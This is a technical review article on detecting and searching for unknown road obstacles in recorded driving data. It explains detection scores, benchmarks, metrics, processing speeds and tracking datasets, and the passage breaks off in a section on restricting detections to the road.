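# Retrieving unknown road obstacles from recorded driving data for automated-driving safety

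## Unknown road obstacles and the reasons for searching recorded drives

An automated vehicle's perception system is the software that turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings. Developers train it on labelled examples, which cannot cover everything that might end up in a lane. An out-of-distribution (OoD) road obstacle is an object on the drivable road whose category was absent from the training data. It could be lost cargo, an animal or a toy. Some of these objects already appear in developers' large, mostly unlabelled archives of recorded driving. Engineers search the archives for them to investigate a failure, and then to test and retrain the perception system.

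*Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (Shoeb, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presents the first system that searches recorded drives for road obstacles using a typed query. It motivates the system with a hypothetical accident in which a self-driving car hits a dog. Experts investigating the root cause want recordings of other encounters with dogs so that they can reproduce the error and study how the perception system interpreted the scene before the impact.

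In May 2023, a driverless Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco. Guzman (2023), in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*, reported the company's initial finding that the system had correctly identified the dog but could not avoid it. Hitting a dog therefore doesn't prove that the dog was unknown to the software. For accidents of this kind, the useful recordings show animals that appear too late to avoid, whatever label the software gave them. Another Waymo car hit an unleashed dog in San Francisco in late 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

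### A closed list of classes

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Engineers fix the list of classes before training, and the common driving datasets have only 11 to 19, according to Shoeb and colleagues. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) lists the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of urban street scenes. Eleven are background: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain and sky. The other eight can move: person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. The list has no class for animals and no catch-all class for other objects.

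A network trained on this list computes one raw score $z_k$ per class for each pixel. A function called softmax then turns the 19 scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{19} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a pixel on the dog's back scores 8 for road and 1 for each of the other 18 classes. Softmax gives road a probability of about 98%. Scores of 1 for road and −6 for every other class would give the same probability, because only the differences between scores count. The probability therefore measures how far road scored above the other classes, but not whether road was a good match.

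*Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows a segmentation network labelling a dog on the road as road. This is among the worst possible mistakes, because the car would at least have had something to brake for if the network had labelled the dog as a person. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this problem, attributes the error to the model's closed list of classes, which has no option for "none of the known categories", and to its tendency to be overconfident about objects absent from its training data. The problem has persisted through several generations of networks, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still starts from a closed-set model that misses obstacles on the road. The usual remedy is a separate out-of-distribution (OoD) score for each pixel or region, which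 is higher the less that pixel or region resembles any known class.

### OoD objects, anomalies and corner cases

Researchers use several terms inconsistently for objects that a model was not prepared for. In the survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) define an out-of-distribution (OoD) object as one from a semantic category absent from the training data. They define an anomaly as a rare or unusual member of a known category, such as an atypical type of vehicle, which a model may well label correctly. Chan and colleagues instead use "anomaly" for any object that fits none of the training classes, which matches the survey's definition of an OoD object and excludes a car in a novel colour.

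The term "corner case" is broader than "unknown obstacle". Bolte and colleagues define it as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern automated driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera's view of the sky is hard to predict, but it is not a corner case because it rarely matters for driving. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) sorts corner cases by level, from faulty pixels, through changes of weather or place, new objects and unusual arrangements of objects, to scenarios that unfold over a sequence of images. Many of these involve only known classes. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The company said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, the Los Angeles Times reported. "Person" is a known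 class in the Cityscapes list, and the difficulty was the short time to react, so a search for unknown objects would not be the right way to find similar events.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, argue that defining corner cases by example ignores the data a given model was trained on. For example, one earlier taxonomy lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although some commercial systems drive themselves only in traffic jams. Schmidt et al. instead define a new observation $x$ with label $y$ as a corner case if its probability under the training data is close to zero, $P(x, y) \approx 0$. A corner case is semantic if a new kind of object appears in an otherwise familiar scene, and covariate if the whole image changes, as in fog, while the objects in it stay familiar. Under this definition, a corner case stops being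 one as soon as engineers add such data to the training set.

"Unknown" also describes a relation between an object and one model's training data. A dog is unknown to a model trained on Cityscapes but known to a model with a class for dogs, and a software update can change whether it is known. The LostAndFound dataset of road obstacles wrongly marks children and bicycles as anomalies, as Chan and colleagues point out, though Cityscapes contains both. Class boundaries are also unclear, such as whether a rickshaw counts as a car, so their benchmark has a second task of finding every object on the road, known or unknown.

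Rarity is also a separate property. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), a large test of image search for driving, covers 90 classes chosen because they seldom occur in driving data, including the train, which Cityscapes lists as an ordinary class.

### Recorded, staged and synthetic scenes

Engineers who need images of dogs on roads could also film such scenes or generate them. Filming is a safety problem because nobody can responsibly release animals or loose cargo in front of moving traffic. In their survey, Shoeb and colleagues attribute the overly simple street scenes in current OoD datasets mainly to this safety problem. In one of the two datasets of Chan and colleagues, the obstacles include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Waiting for real obstacles to appear on new drives is slow because they are rare on the road, which is also why few appear in existing recordings.

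Generating synthetic data is the more serious alternative to searching recorded drives, and it has improved a great deal since 2023. Waymo (2026) describes a world model, a generative model that produces camera and lidar data of driving scenes from text prompts, driving inputs and road layouts. Its examples include a tornado, a lion and an elephant in the street. Because the underlying model learned from a very large and diverse set of videos, it can produce situations that the company's fleet never observed, which no search of the fleet's recordings could find.

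Shoeb and colleagues questioned whether generated data covers the variety of the real world and how much it differs from what a real camera records (the "domain gap"). *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) still treats the gap as a practical problem, but recommends synthetic scenes for testing models, since an experimenter can change one condition at a time and see where a model fails.

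Results on training with synthetic data are mixed. *SynthDrive* (2025) reports that adding synthetic A-frame signs and warning tripods, at about a fifth of the volume of the real data, raised average precision on rare categories by 3.5%. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, found that in many earlier comparisons the models given synthetic data had trained for twice as long as those given real data alone. With equal training length, the model trained on real data alone scored 38.4 on a standard detection measure, while models given synthetic data from five earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1. Their own method inserts 3D objects into real video. Adding 420 such samples to 28,130 real ones raised the score from 34.5 to 36.1 at the normal training length, but only from 38.4 to 38.7 at double length.

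The most direct test of searching for images against generating them comes from outside driving. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same image classifier either on pictures of the target classes generated by Stable Diffusion or on real pictures retrieved from the two-billion-image collection used to train it. On a benchmark of aircraft types, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Retrieved images matched or beat generated ones on all five benchmarks. The researchers reasoned that a generator cannot hold more information about the world than its training data, so one may as well search that data directly.

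That argument is weaker when the generator was trained on data the searcher does not have, as Waymo's world model was. The generator that Geng and colleagues used is also now several years old. For training, it therefore probably makes sense to search for real examples first and then generate what the archive lacks. The two methods can also be combined, since Waymo can start a simulation from a recorded event and vary what happens next. But the investigators' question, whether the fleet has met a dog before and what the software did then, can be settled only from the recordings.

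### What makes the search hard

The objects are rare and small. In *SearchAD*, 30 of the 90 classes each occur in fewer than 250 of 344,966 images, or less than one image in 1,300, and some occur in fewer than 50. Embacher and colleagues give a median size of under 28 × 28 pixels for their category of loose objects such as balls, pallets and shopping carts. That is less than 0.04% of a two-megapixel frame.

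Almost nobody has labelled unknown obstacles in recorded drives. For *SearchAD*, people inspected all 423,798 images by hand, taking more than a minute per image and over 7,000 hours in total across eight months. At ten frames per second, that many images would amount to less than twelve hours of driving, whereas Shoeb and colleagues describe archives of up to millions of hours.

Most of the processing for a search therefore has to happen without labels and before anyone types a query. In the approach that Shoeb and colleagues introduced, a detector first marks regions on the road that resemble no known class. Further steps discard false alarms and link the detections of one obstacle across consecutive frames into an obstacle track. The software crops each detection from its image, converts the crop into a list of numbers called an embedding, and stores it. When an investigator types "dog",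 the system compares the query with the stored embeddings and returns the best-matching tracks. People then review the results, and engineers can use the confirmed scenes to test and retrain the perception system.

### Comparing a query with a picture

An embedding represents an image or a text as a list of numbers, which marks a point in a space where similar contents lie close together. Several of the models that Embacher and colleagues tested use 1,024 numbers per image. A vision-language model such as CLIP is trained on images and texts together and places both in the same space, so a search for "dog" can return a picture of a dog that has no caption.

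The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For an image embedding $\mathbf{g}$ and a text embedding $\mathbf{f}$ it is

$$s(\mathbf{g}, \mathbf{f}) = \frac{\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{f}}{\lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. The result lies between −1 and 1. For example, suppose each vector has two numbers instead of 1,024 and the query is (3, 4). A crop at (6, 8) points in the same direction and scores 1. A crop at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and a crop at (4, −3) is at right angles to the query and scores 0. The system can rank all crops by this score or return those above a chosen threshold. The score is not a probability, so 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance that the crop shows a dog.

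### Measuring a search

Precision is the share of returned items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that are returned. When relevant items are rare, even a low false positive rate can make precision low. If 100 of a million frames show a dog, a filter that returns all 100 and wrongly returns 1% of the rest has perfect recall. But it also gives the reviewer about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision is about 1%.

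Both values depend on how far down the list one reads. Average precision summarizes the whole ranking in one number. It is the sum of the precision values at the rank of each relevant item, divided by the total number of relevant items in the archive. For example, if the archive holds three relevant clips and the search ranks them first, third and fifth, precision at those ranks is 1, 2/3 and 3/5, so average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3, or about 0.76. Mean average precision, the main measure in *SearchAD*, is the mean of this value over many queries.

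The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which Shoeb and colleagues report, measures nearly the same thing. To compute it, one lowers the similarity threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. In the example, each relevant clip adds a strip one third wide and as high as the precision at its rank. The two measures differ only in how one joins the points. Researchers also compute AUPRC over pixels to judge how well a detector separates obstacle from road, but that score is a poor guide to how many clips a search will find.

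These averages are of limited use in an accident investigation because they hardly distinguish a clip that a patient reviewer could still reach from one that no reviewer will ever see. If the third clip were at rank 500 instead of rank 5, average precision would fall to 0.558. If the detector had missed the obstacle, so that the clip never entered the index, it would be 0.556. Recall has a more basic problem outside the benchmarks, because its denominator is the total number of relevant clips, which nobody knows in an unlabelled archive.

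## Detecting objects that a perception system was not trained on

An OoD detector takes a camera image and returns a map with one score per pixel. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$ it is a function

$$s: [0,1]^{H \times W \times 3} \to \mathbb{R}^{H \times W}$$

where the three input values per pixel are red, green and blue. Engineers choose a threshold $\delta$, and the software flags every pixel that scores above it. Flagged pixels that touch form one detected region.

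### Measuring a detector

Most papers use the same two test sets. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow, with 388 obstacles of 31 types. LostAndFound-NoKnown has 1,043 images with 1,709 obstacles in seven categories. It is LostAndFound without the mislabelled children and bicycles. Its camera, lighting and region match those of Cityscapes, which most of the detectors were trained on, so it is the easier test in that respect.

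Researchers report pixel-level AUPRC, here on a scale from 0 to 100, and the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is just low enough to flag 95% of all obstacle pixels. If the road fills a million pixels of an image, an FPR95 of 0.1% means about 1,000 wrongly flagged pixels, enough to form one false obstacle of about 32 × 32 pixels.

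Both measures favour large objects, since one nearby sofa of 50,000 pixels counts as much as 50 distant boxes of 1,000 pixels each. The component-level F1 score counts objects instead. A component is a set of connected pixels with the same label. A real obstacle counts as found if its overlap with the predicted regions, divided by their combined area, exceeds a limit $\tau$. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if the share of its pixels that lie on real obstacles is $\tau$ or less. With TP obstacles found, FN missed and FP false alarms,

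$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

A detector that finds 8 of 10 obstacles and raises 4 false alarms has an F1 of 16/22, or 0.73. SegmentMeIfYouCan averages F1 over values of $\tau$ from 0.25 to 0.75. A detector can have an excellent AUPRC but a mediocre F1 if it breaks obstacles into fragments or scatters small false alarms over the road.

### Softmax confidence and entropy

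The simplest score is one minus the highest softmax probability, which the segmentation network computes anyway. Entropy uses all the probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{19} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to about 2.94, when all 19 classes are equally likely. The dog pixel from the earlier example has an entropy of only 0.13, so it looks like ordinary road by either measure.

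Max logit skips softmax and uses the negative of the highest raw score. This separates the two pixels that looked the same after softmax. The pixel with a raw score of 8 for road gets −8, and the one with a raw score of 1 gets −1, which is more suspicious. In their 2025 survey, Shoeb and colleagues compared max logit with entropy on one modern network. On LostAndFound, max logit reached an AUPRC of 60.2 and entropy 36.9, but on SegmentMeIfYouCan both reached 42.7. Max logit does not help with the dog, whose raw score for road is high.

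Entropy can also be high where there is no unknown object. A pixel on a worn kerb, for example, might be road or sidewalk, which are both known classes. Statisticians call uncertainty from ambiguous or noisy data aleatoric, and uncertainty from a lack of training data epistemic. Only epistemic uncertainty points to an unknown object, but the entropy of a prediction is the sum of the two. In principle, one can estimate the epistemic part by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. But such ensembles have done badly on these benchmarks, with an AUPRC of 1.1 on SegmentMeIfYouCan and 2.9 on LostAndFound, compared with 15.7 and 30.1 for plain softmax.

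### Density and reconstruction

A density model learns which image features are common in ordinary driving scenes and gives a low probability to the rest, so it needs no examples of obstacles. An early version used a normalizing flow, a network that converts a complicated distribution into a simple one whose density is easy to compute. It reached an AUPRC of 61.7 on LostAndFound but only 0.8 on SegmentMeIfYouCan, probably because snow and darkness differed from its training data as much as the obstacles did. Shoeb and colleagues note that density models also give a low density to rare examples of known classes, and that in image classification, such models sometimes give a higher likelihood to a different dataset than to the one they were trained on.

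Better features have since removed much of this weakness. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) fitted flows to features from DINOv3, a general vision model trained without labels. With one flow and the same network architecture, average precision on their validation sets rose from 51.9 with features learned from labelled ImageNet photos to 68.7 with DINOv3 features. Giving the flow the class of each training feature accounted for 10.7 of the 68.7 points.

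Reconstruction methods redraw the image from the predicted label map. If the network labelled a dog as road, the redrawn image shows bare asphalt in its place, and the difference from the photograph becomes the out-of-distribution (OoD) score. The original version scored 37.7 on SegmentMeIfYouCan. A later one, DaCUP, learns to redraw only the road and discards false alarms that it can predict from their surroundings. It reached 81.5 without any example obstacles. These methods are slow because they have to segment the image, generate a second one and compare the two.

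### Distance to the nearest known feature

A detector can also store examples of known surfaces and measure how far a new piece of image is from the closest one. *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) does this with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. DINOv2 cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and describes each with 1,024 numbers. During training, PixOOD condenses the patches of each class into up to 1,000 prototypes. A single average per class is too crude, because a wheel and a windscreen both belong to the class "car" but look different. It gave a mean average precision of 88.1 over three road datasets, compared with 94.8 for 1,000 prototypes.

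For each class, PixOOD then computes a new patch's distance to the nearest prototype and its raw score from a small classifier. It compares how likely this pair is among known patches with how likely it is under a broad distribution chosen to represent everything else, and converts the ratio into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 means that only 5% of the known training patches look at least as unusual, so an engineer who can tolerate 5% false alarms on known surfaces can set the threshold at 0.95. This false-alarm rate holds for scenes like those in training but may not hold in snow.

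PixOOD works because DINOv2 features already separate many kinds of object that nobody labelled for driving. Its weakness is the patch size, which makes small obstacles hard to locate, as Delić and colleagues note.

### Masks and the "Rejected by All" score

With softmax, some known class has to win at every pixel. Mask2Former, a segmentation network from 2022, avoids this by splitting the work in two. It proposes $N$ masks, each of which gives every pixel a value $m_i$ between 0 and 1. For each mask it also computes class probabilities $p_i(k)$ over the $K$ known classes plus an extra class for "none of these". The score of class $k$ at a pixel is

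$$q_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(k)\, m_i$$

If no mask of a known class covers the pixel, all of its class scores can be low at once. Nayal and colleagues built the "Rejected by All" (RbA) score on this in 2023:

$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tanh(q_k)$$

The function tanh leaves small values almost unchanged and levels off at 1, so overlapping masks of the same class cannot add up to an arbitrarily large score.

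Take three known classes: road, car and person. Suppose a single mask fully covers a road pixel, so $m = 1$, and its class probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. These are then also the class scores, and

$$\text{RbA} = -(0.740 + 0.030 + 0.020) \approx -0.79$$

A pixel on an unknown object lies under a mask with class probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.89 is assigned to "none of these". Its RbA is −(0.050 + 0.040 + 0.020), or about −0.11. The unknown pixel correctly has the higher score. Class scores are never negative, so RbA ranges from $-K$ to 0, although the survey by Shoeb and colleagues gives the range as 0 to $K$.

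The method depends on Mask2Former's design, so engineers can't simply add it to another network. It also used a backbone of about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for a car's computer.

### Training with stand-in obstacles

Outlier exposure gives the network example obstacles during training. Engineers typically cut objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, paste them into street scenes, and fine-tune the network to give the pasted pixels a high OoD score. The maximized entropy method trains the network to make its class probabilities on these pixels more equal, while RbA trains it to lower all their class scores.

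Exposure improves detection substantially. On the survey's modern network, maximized entropy raised AUPRC from 42.7 to 81.5 on SegmentMeIfYouCan and from 36.9 to 85.4 on LostAndFound. RbA already performed well without exposure, but adding it raised AUPRC on SegmentMeIfYouCan from 87.9 to 95.1 and cut FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.08%.

In experiments by Shoeb and colleagues, maximized entropy and RbA made segmentation of the known classes less accurate, lowering mean intersection over union by 1.6 and 2.5 points respectively. This usual measure of segmentation accuracy divides the overlap between predicted and true pixels by their combined area for each class, then averages over the classes. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes RbA as harmless to the known classes, which doesn't fit that measurement. A car encounters pedestrians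 far more often than lost cargo, so on the road even a small loss of accuracy on the known classes can outweigh the benefit of detecting unknown objects. The loss matters less for searching an archive, because the detector there need not be the network that drives the car.

Engineers can also avoid the loss by leaving the original network unchanged and training a separate module for unknown objects. One such module, UEM, reached an AUPRC of 94.4 on SegmentMeIfYouCan, almost as high as RbA's.

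Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, measured how learning to detect unknown objects affects accuracy on known classes. They studied object detectors, which draw boxes instead of labelling pixels, and used an image generator to insert unusual objects into street scenes. Average precision across the known classes fell by at most about 2 points, with a drop of 3.5 points for bicycles and 1.2 for cars. Training with a quarter of the altered images raised average precision on unknown obstacles from 12.0 to 46.4, compared with 48.7 when using all of them, and lowered it on the known classes by only 0.4 points.

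Researchers disagree about whether an object still counts as unknown once a network has seen it in training. Vojíř and colleagues reject outlier exposure because choosing the stand-ins means assuming what anomalies look like, which contradicts the idea of an anomaly. Shoeb and colleagues use the technique but also question whether the objects shown are still unknown, and warn that a network may overfit to them.

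Detectors trained with inserted objects seem to learn something general about objects that don't belong in a street, and varying the inserted objects seems to help. The best evidence comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who inserted 90 object types, 20 of which also occurred in the test sets. They retrained without those 20 and, for comparison, without 20 types that never occur in the tests. For one detector, average precision on LostAndFound fell from 29.2 to 25.6 without the overlapping types and to 25.1 without the unrelated ones. If the detector had only memorized the test objects, removing the overlapping types should have lowered precision much more than removing the unrelated ones.

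Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that using pasted COCO objects as stand-ins for unknown obstacles trains a network to notice foreign textures, so that it overlooks a traffic cone or a bin in the middle of a lane. They therefore also pasted objects from Cityscapes roadsides onto the roads in that dataset. Adding these 6,000 images to the usual training material raised average precision on RoadAnomaly, a set of web photographs, from 92.1 to 94.1.

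### Likelihood ratios

With stand-in obstacles available, one can model both sides of the decision. A likelihood ratio divides the density of a feature $x$ among obstacles by its density among free road:

$$\text{LR}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{obstacle}}(x)}{p_{\text{free}}(x)}$$

The ratio of a feature's density on obstacles to its density on free road corrects a flaw of pure density models, which can miss a feature that is fairly common on free road but much more common on obstacles. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test misses fewer obstacles at the same rate of false alarms, provided that both densities are right. Nobody knows the true density of all possible obstacles, but the method works as long as a new obstacle resembles the reference obstacles more than it resembles the road.

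In *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues apply the likelihood ratio to whole segments. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose model, first divides the image into segments without identifying what they show. Its internal features describe each segment with 2,048 numbers. The software compares these with 10,000 reference segments of free road and 10,000 of obstacles, and labels the segment an obstacle if the ratio exceeds 1, so nobody has to tune a threshold. This rule ignores how rare obstacles are and therefore labels too many segments as obstacles, which the researchers accept as the safer error.

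The reference obstacles came from labelled recordings by a real test vehicle. This is an advantage over methods that only had pasted COCO objects, so the benchmark comparison is somewhat unequal.

### Results on the two main benchmarks

The survey by Shoeb and colleagues compares 25 entries on SegmentMeIfYouCan and 16 on LostAndFound. These are its figures for the methods described above:

| Method | Stand-in obstacles | SegmentMeIfYouCan: AUPRC / FPR95 / F1 | LostAndFound: AUPRC / FPR95 / F1 |
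|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | yes | 95.12 / 0.08 / 57.44 | 79.25 / 22.57 / 59.31 |
| Segment-level likelihood ratio | yes | 92.00 / 0.20 / 78.40 | 83.70 / 100.00 / 72.60 |
| PixOOD | no | 88.90 / 0.30 / 50.82 | 85.07 / 4.46 / 44.41 |
| Maximized entropy | yes | 85.07 / 0.75 / 48.51 | 77.90 / 9.70 / 49.92 |
| DaCUP (reconstruction) | no | 81.50 / 1.13 / 46.01 | 81.37 / 7.36 / 51.14 |
| Highest softmax probability | no | 15.72 / 16.60 / 6.25 | 30.14 / 33.20 / 10.32 |
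| Early density model | no | 0.82 / 46.38 / 2.31 | 61.70 / 10.36 / 27.55 |

RbA has the best pixel scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan, but its F1 is 21 points below that of the segment-level method. Shoeb and colleagues attribute such gaps to how mask networks find unknown objects, which is by taking the pixels left over after the known masks are in place. These pixels often don't form a whole object. UNO also builds on Mask2Former but learns a separate mask for stand-in obstacles, and it reached an AUPRC of 93.2 and an F1 of 77.7, so the problem isn't inherent in Mask2Former.

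The segment-level method's FPR95 of 100% on LostAndFound is probably correct, although it looks like a misprint. SAM produces a mask only where it receives a prompt, and an obstacle without a mask gets no score of its own. If more than 5% of the obstacle pixels have no mask, the method can reach 95% recall only by flagging everything. The same method has the best F1 on that dataset, so it finds many obstacles cleanly but misses others completely, and a search system would never recover those.

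Small differences between the top scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan mean little. Mu and colleagues list RbA at 91.8 instead of 95.1, presumably for a different version. More seriously, the ranking does not carry over to new data. Delić and colleagues took detectors trained on Cityscapes and tested them on road obstacles in ISSU, a newer benchmark. On its temporal subset, average precision was 37.9 for RbA and 84.3 for PixOOD, the reverse of their order on SegmentMeIfYouCan. PixOOD is therefore the safer choice of the two for an archive with varied cameras and weather.

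### Thresholds, road regions and small objects

AUPRC covers all thresholds, but a working system needs a single one. SegmentMeIfYouCan computes its component scores at the threshold that gives the best pixel-level F1 on the labelled test images. Shoeb and colleagues argue that developers rarely have enough labelled examples of unknown objects to choose a threshold this way. Some methods also work only within a narrow range of thresholds, and the benchmark's scores do not show this.

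Their second criticism is that both benchmarks supply the region of interest, the road, and count only the pixels inside it. In a vehicle or an archive, another network has to find the road, and it can make errors too. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) tested their version of PixOOD on LostAndFound with and without this restriction. Its average precision was 87.5 within the given region but 0.2 on the full image, because it raised so many false alarms off the road.

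Vojíř and colleagues avoided that collapse with a variant of PixOOD that uses one calibration for all classes. On two other datasets, it averaged 87.0 on the road and 76.8 on the whole image, while the variant specialized for road and sidewalk scored 95.0 and 25.8. Specializing in the road therefore helps only if the system can locate the road.

The benchmarks also delete predicted regions of fewer than 50 pixels, or about 7 × 7 pixels. This removes noise, but it can also remove correct detections of distant debris. Shoeb and colleagues add that, as a result, the benchmarks don't penalize tiny false alarms scattered across the image.

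### Detectors published in 2026

Several recent detectors rely on general vision models and need little or no training of their own. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, ask SAM 2, the successor of SAM, to segment the road. They mark three points near the bottom of the image as road and two near the top as background, and draw a box around the lower 70%. If $\ell$ is SAM 2's raw road score at a pixel, the OoD score is

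$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell}}$$

Pixels confidently classified as road score near 0, and a box lying on the road scores near 1. On SOS, a dataset of 20 real video sequences with road obstacles, AUPRC rose from 7.1 with a single point prompt to 93.3 with the full set of prompts.

A second model then estimates depth from the same image. The software discards any region at nearly the same depth as the surrounding road, such as a manhole cover or a painted arrow. This raised F1 on SOS from 23.0 to 33.7 but on LostAndFound only from 48.9 to 49.6. The depth test can also discard flat debris.

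On WOS, whose 44 sequences show moving objects such as dogs, balls and skateboards, the training-free method reached an AUPRC of 74.3 and an F1 of 15.1, compared with 97.6 and 43.4 for PixOOD. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacles, it reached 51.3, well above plain softmax but far below the leading methods. It is a quick way to start searching an archive without training data, but a trained detector finds more.

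VL-Anomaly, a detector by He and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to reduce false alarms. It aligns the features of a Mask2Former network with CLIP's text embeddings of the known classes. The features of an oddly shaped cloud are still close to the embedding of "sky", so the cloud gets a low OoD score. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan track where anomalies can appear anywhere in the image, VL-Anomaly has an FPR95 of 3.5%, compared with 14.6% for the network it builds on. It hardly helped on road obstacles, where F1 rose from 69.8 to 70.1 and AUPRC fell from 93.3 to 91.0. This makes sense because the benchmark already excludes sky and trees from the road region.

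LARAD, the detector that Mu and colleagues trained with misplaced roadside objects, adds a small branch to a frozen segmentation network. The branch examines only areas of low softmax confidence. LARAD achieved an AUPRC of 90.6 and an FPR95 of 0.07% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacles. On a LostAndFound subset with many tiny obstacles, its AUPRC was 77.8, compared with 93.6 for PixOOD. Its developers attribute the gap to LARAD's reliance on scene layout.

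SAFe has the best pixel scores of the detectors here, with an AUPRC of 95.5 and an FPR95 of 0.04% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacles. It adds up the densities from three sets of DINOv3 features and averages the result over segments from SAM 3. It then gives the lowest score to everything that SAM 3 identifies as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. On one LostAndFound validation set, Delić and colleagues found that these SAM 3 steps raised average precision from 60.4 to 81.3 but also raised FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. The steps made most obstacles clearer but made the hardest few harder to recover. That may be a poor tradeoff for a search, because later stages can remove false alarms but cannot restore a missed object.

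### Speed

A car needs a detector that keeps up with its camera. An archive can wait, but it is large, and the cost per frame decides how much of it one can afford to process. The last column of this table converts the published speeds into computing time for one hour of recordings at ten frames per second, or 36,000 images:

| Detector | Processor | Frames per second | Time for one recorded hour |
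|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | RTX A6000 | 0.13 | 77 hours |
| RbA | A100 | 5.5 | 1.8 hours |
| VL-Anomaly | RTX 3090 | 6.7 | 1.5 hours |
| LARAD | RTX 4090 | 13.8 | 44 minutes |
| Real-time PixOOD | Jetson AGX Orin (embedded) | 75 | 8 minutes |
| Real-time PixOOD | RTX 4060 (desktop) | 182 | 3.3 minutes |

The processors and image sizes differ, so only the large gaps are informative. For a million recorded hours, SAFe would need about 77 million processor-hours, three quarters of them for SAM 3, and real-time PixOOD would need about 55,000. One could therefore run a fast detector on every image and run SAFe only on the images the fast detector flags, though SAFe could not then find obstacles in the images that were not flagged.

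de Martino and colleagues made PixOOD about 20 times faster than the original code on the same hardware, mainly by moving its scoring step from the main processor to the graphics processor and compiling the whole pipeline for that chip. They also switched to a much smaller version of DINOv2, which did not lower accuracy on LostAndFound. But they measured that accuracy on images 2,048 pixels wide and the top speeds on images scaled down to 640. At that size, an object that was 28 pixels wide shrinks to about nine, less than the width of a single DINOv2 patch.

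## Removing false alarms and following an obstacle from frame to frame

A detector's score map contains errors in almost every frame. Shadows and kerbs can score high, and the detector may flag a real obstacle in one frame and miss it in the next. A search system needs one entry per obstacle, with all the frames that show it. Shoeb and colleagues' search system therefore discards detections off the road, filters the rest with a small statistical model, and links the remaining detections across frames.

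### Test videos

Until 2022, test sets of real road obstacles contained only single images or a few scattered frames per scene, so nobody could properly measure how well software follows an unknown object. Maag, Chan and colleagues published three video datasets for this purpose in *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* (2022), two of which are labeled.

| Dataset | Footage | Sequences | Object types | Labels |
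|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) | real, 25 frames per second | 20 | 13 | every eighth frame, 1,129 in total |
| CARLA-WildLife | synthetic, 10 frames per second | 26 | 18 | every frame |
| Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences (WOS) | real, moving objects | 44 | 7 | none until Shoeb and colleagues labelled it |

In SOS, a vehicle approaches objects that the researchers placed on the street, such as umbrellas, balls and scooters, from 20 m away. The average sequence has 56 labelled frames and lasts about 18 seconds, so the vehicle moves at roughly walking pace. A tracker therefore gets far more frames of each obstacle than it would at normal driving speeds.

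CARLA-WildLife comes from the driving simulator CARLA. The simulated car drives at up to 50 km/h towards 3D models of obstacles such as dogs, crows and canoes, with up to four in a frame.

### Restricting detections to the road

The region of interest starts from the segmentation network's prediction of the road. If the network labels a box in the lane as anything other than road, the predicted road has a hole where the box stands, and a filter that kept only road pixels would discard the box.

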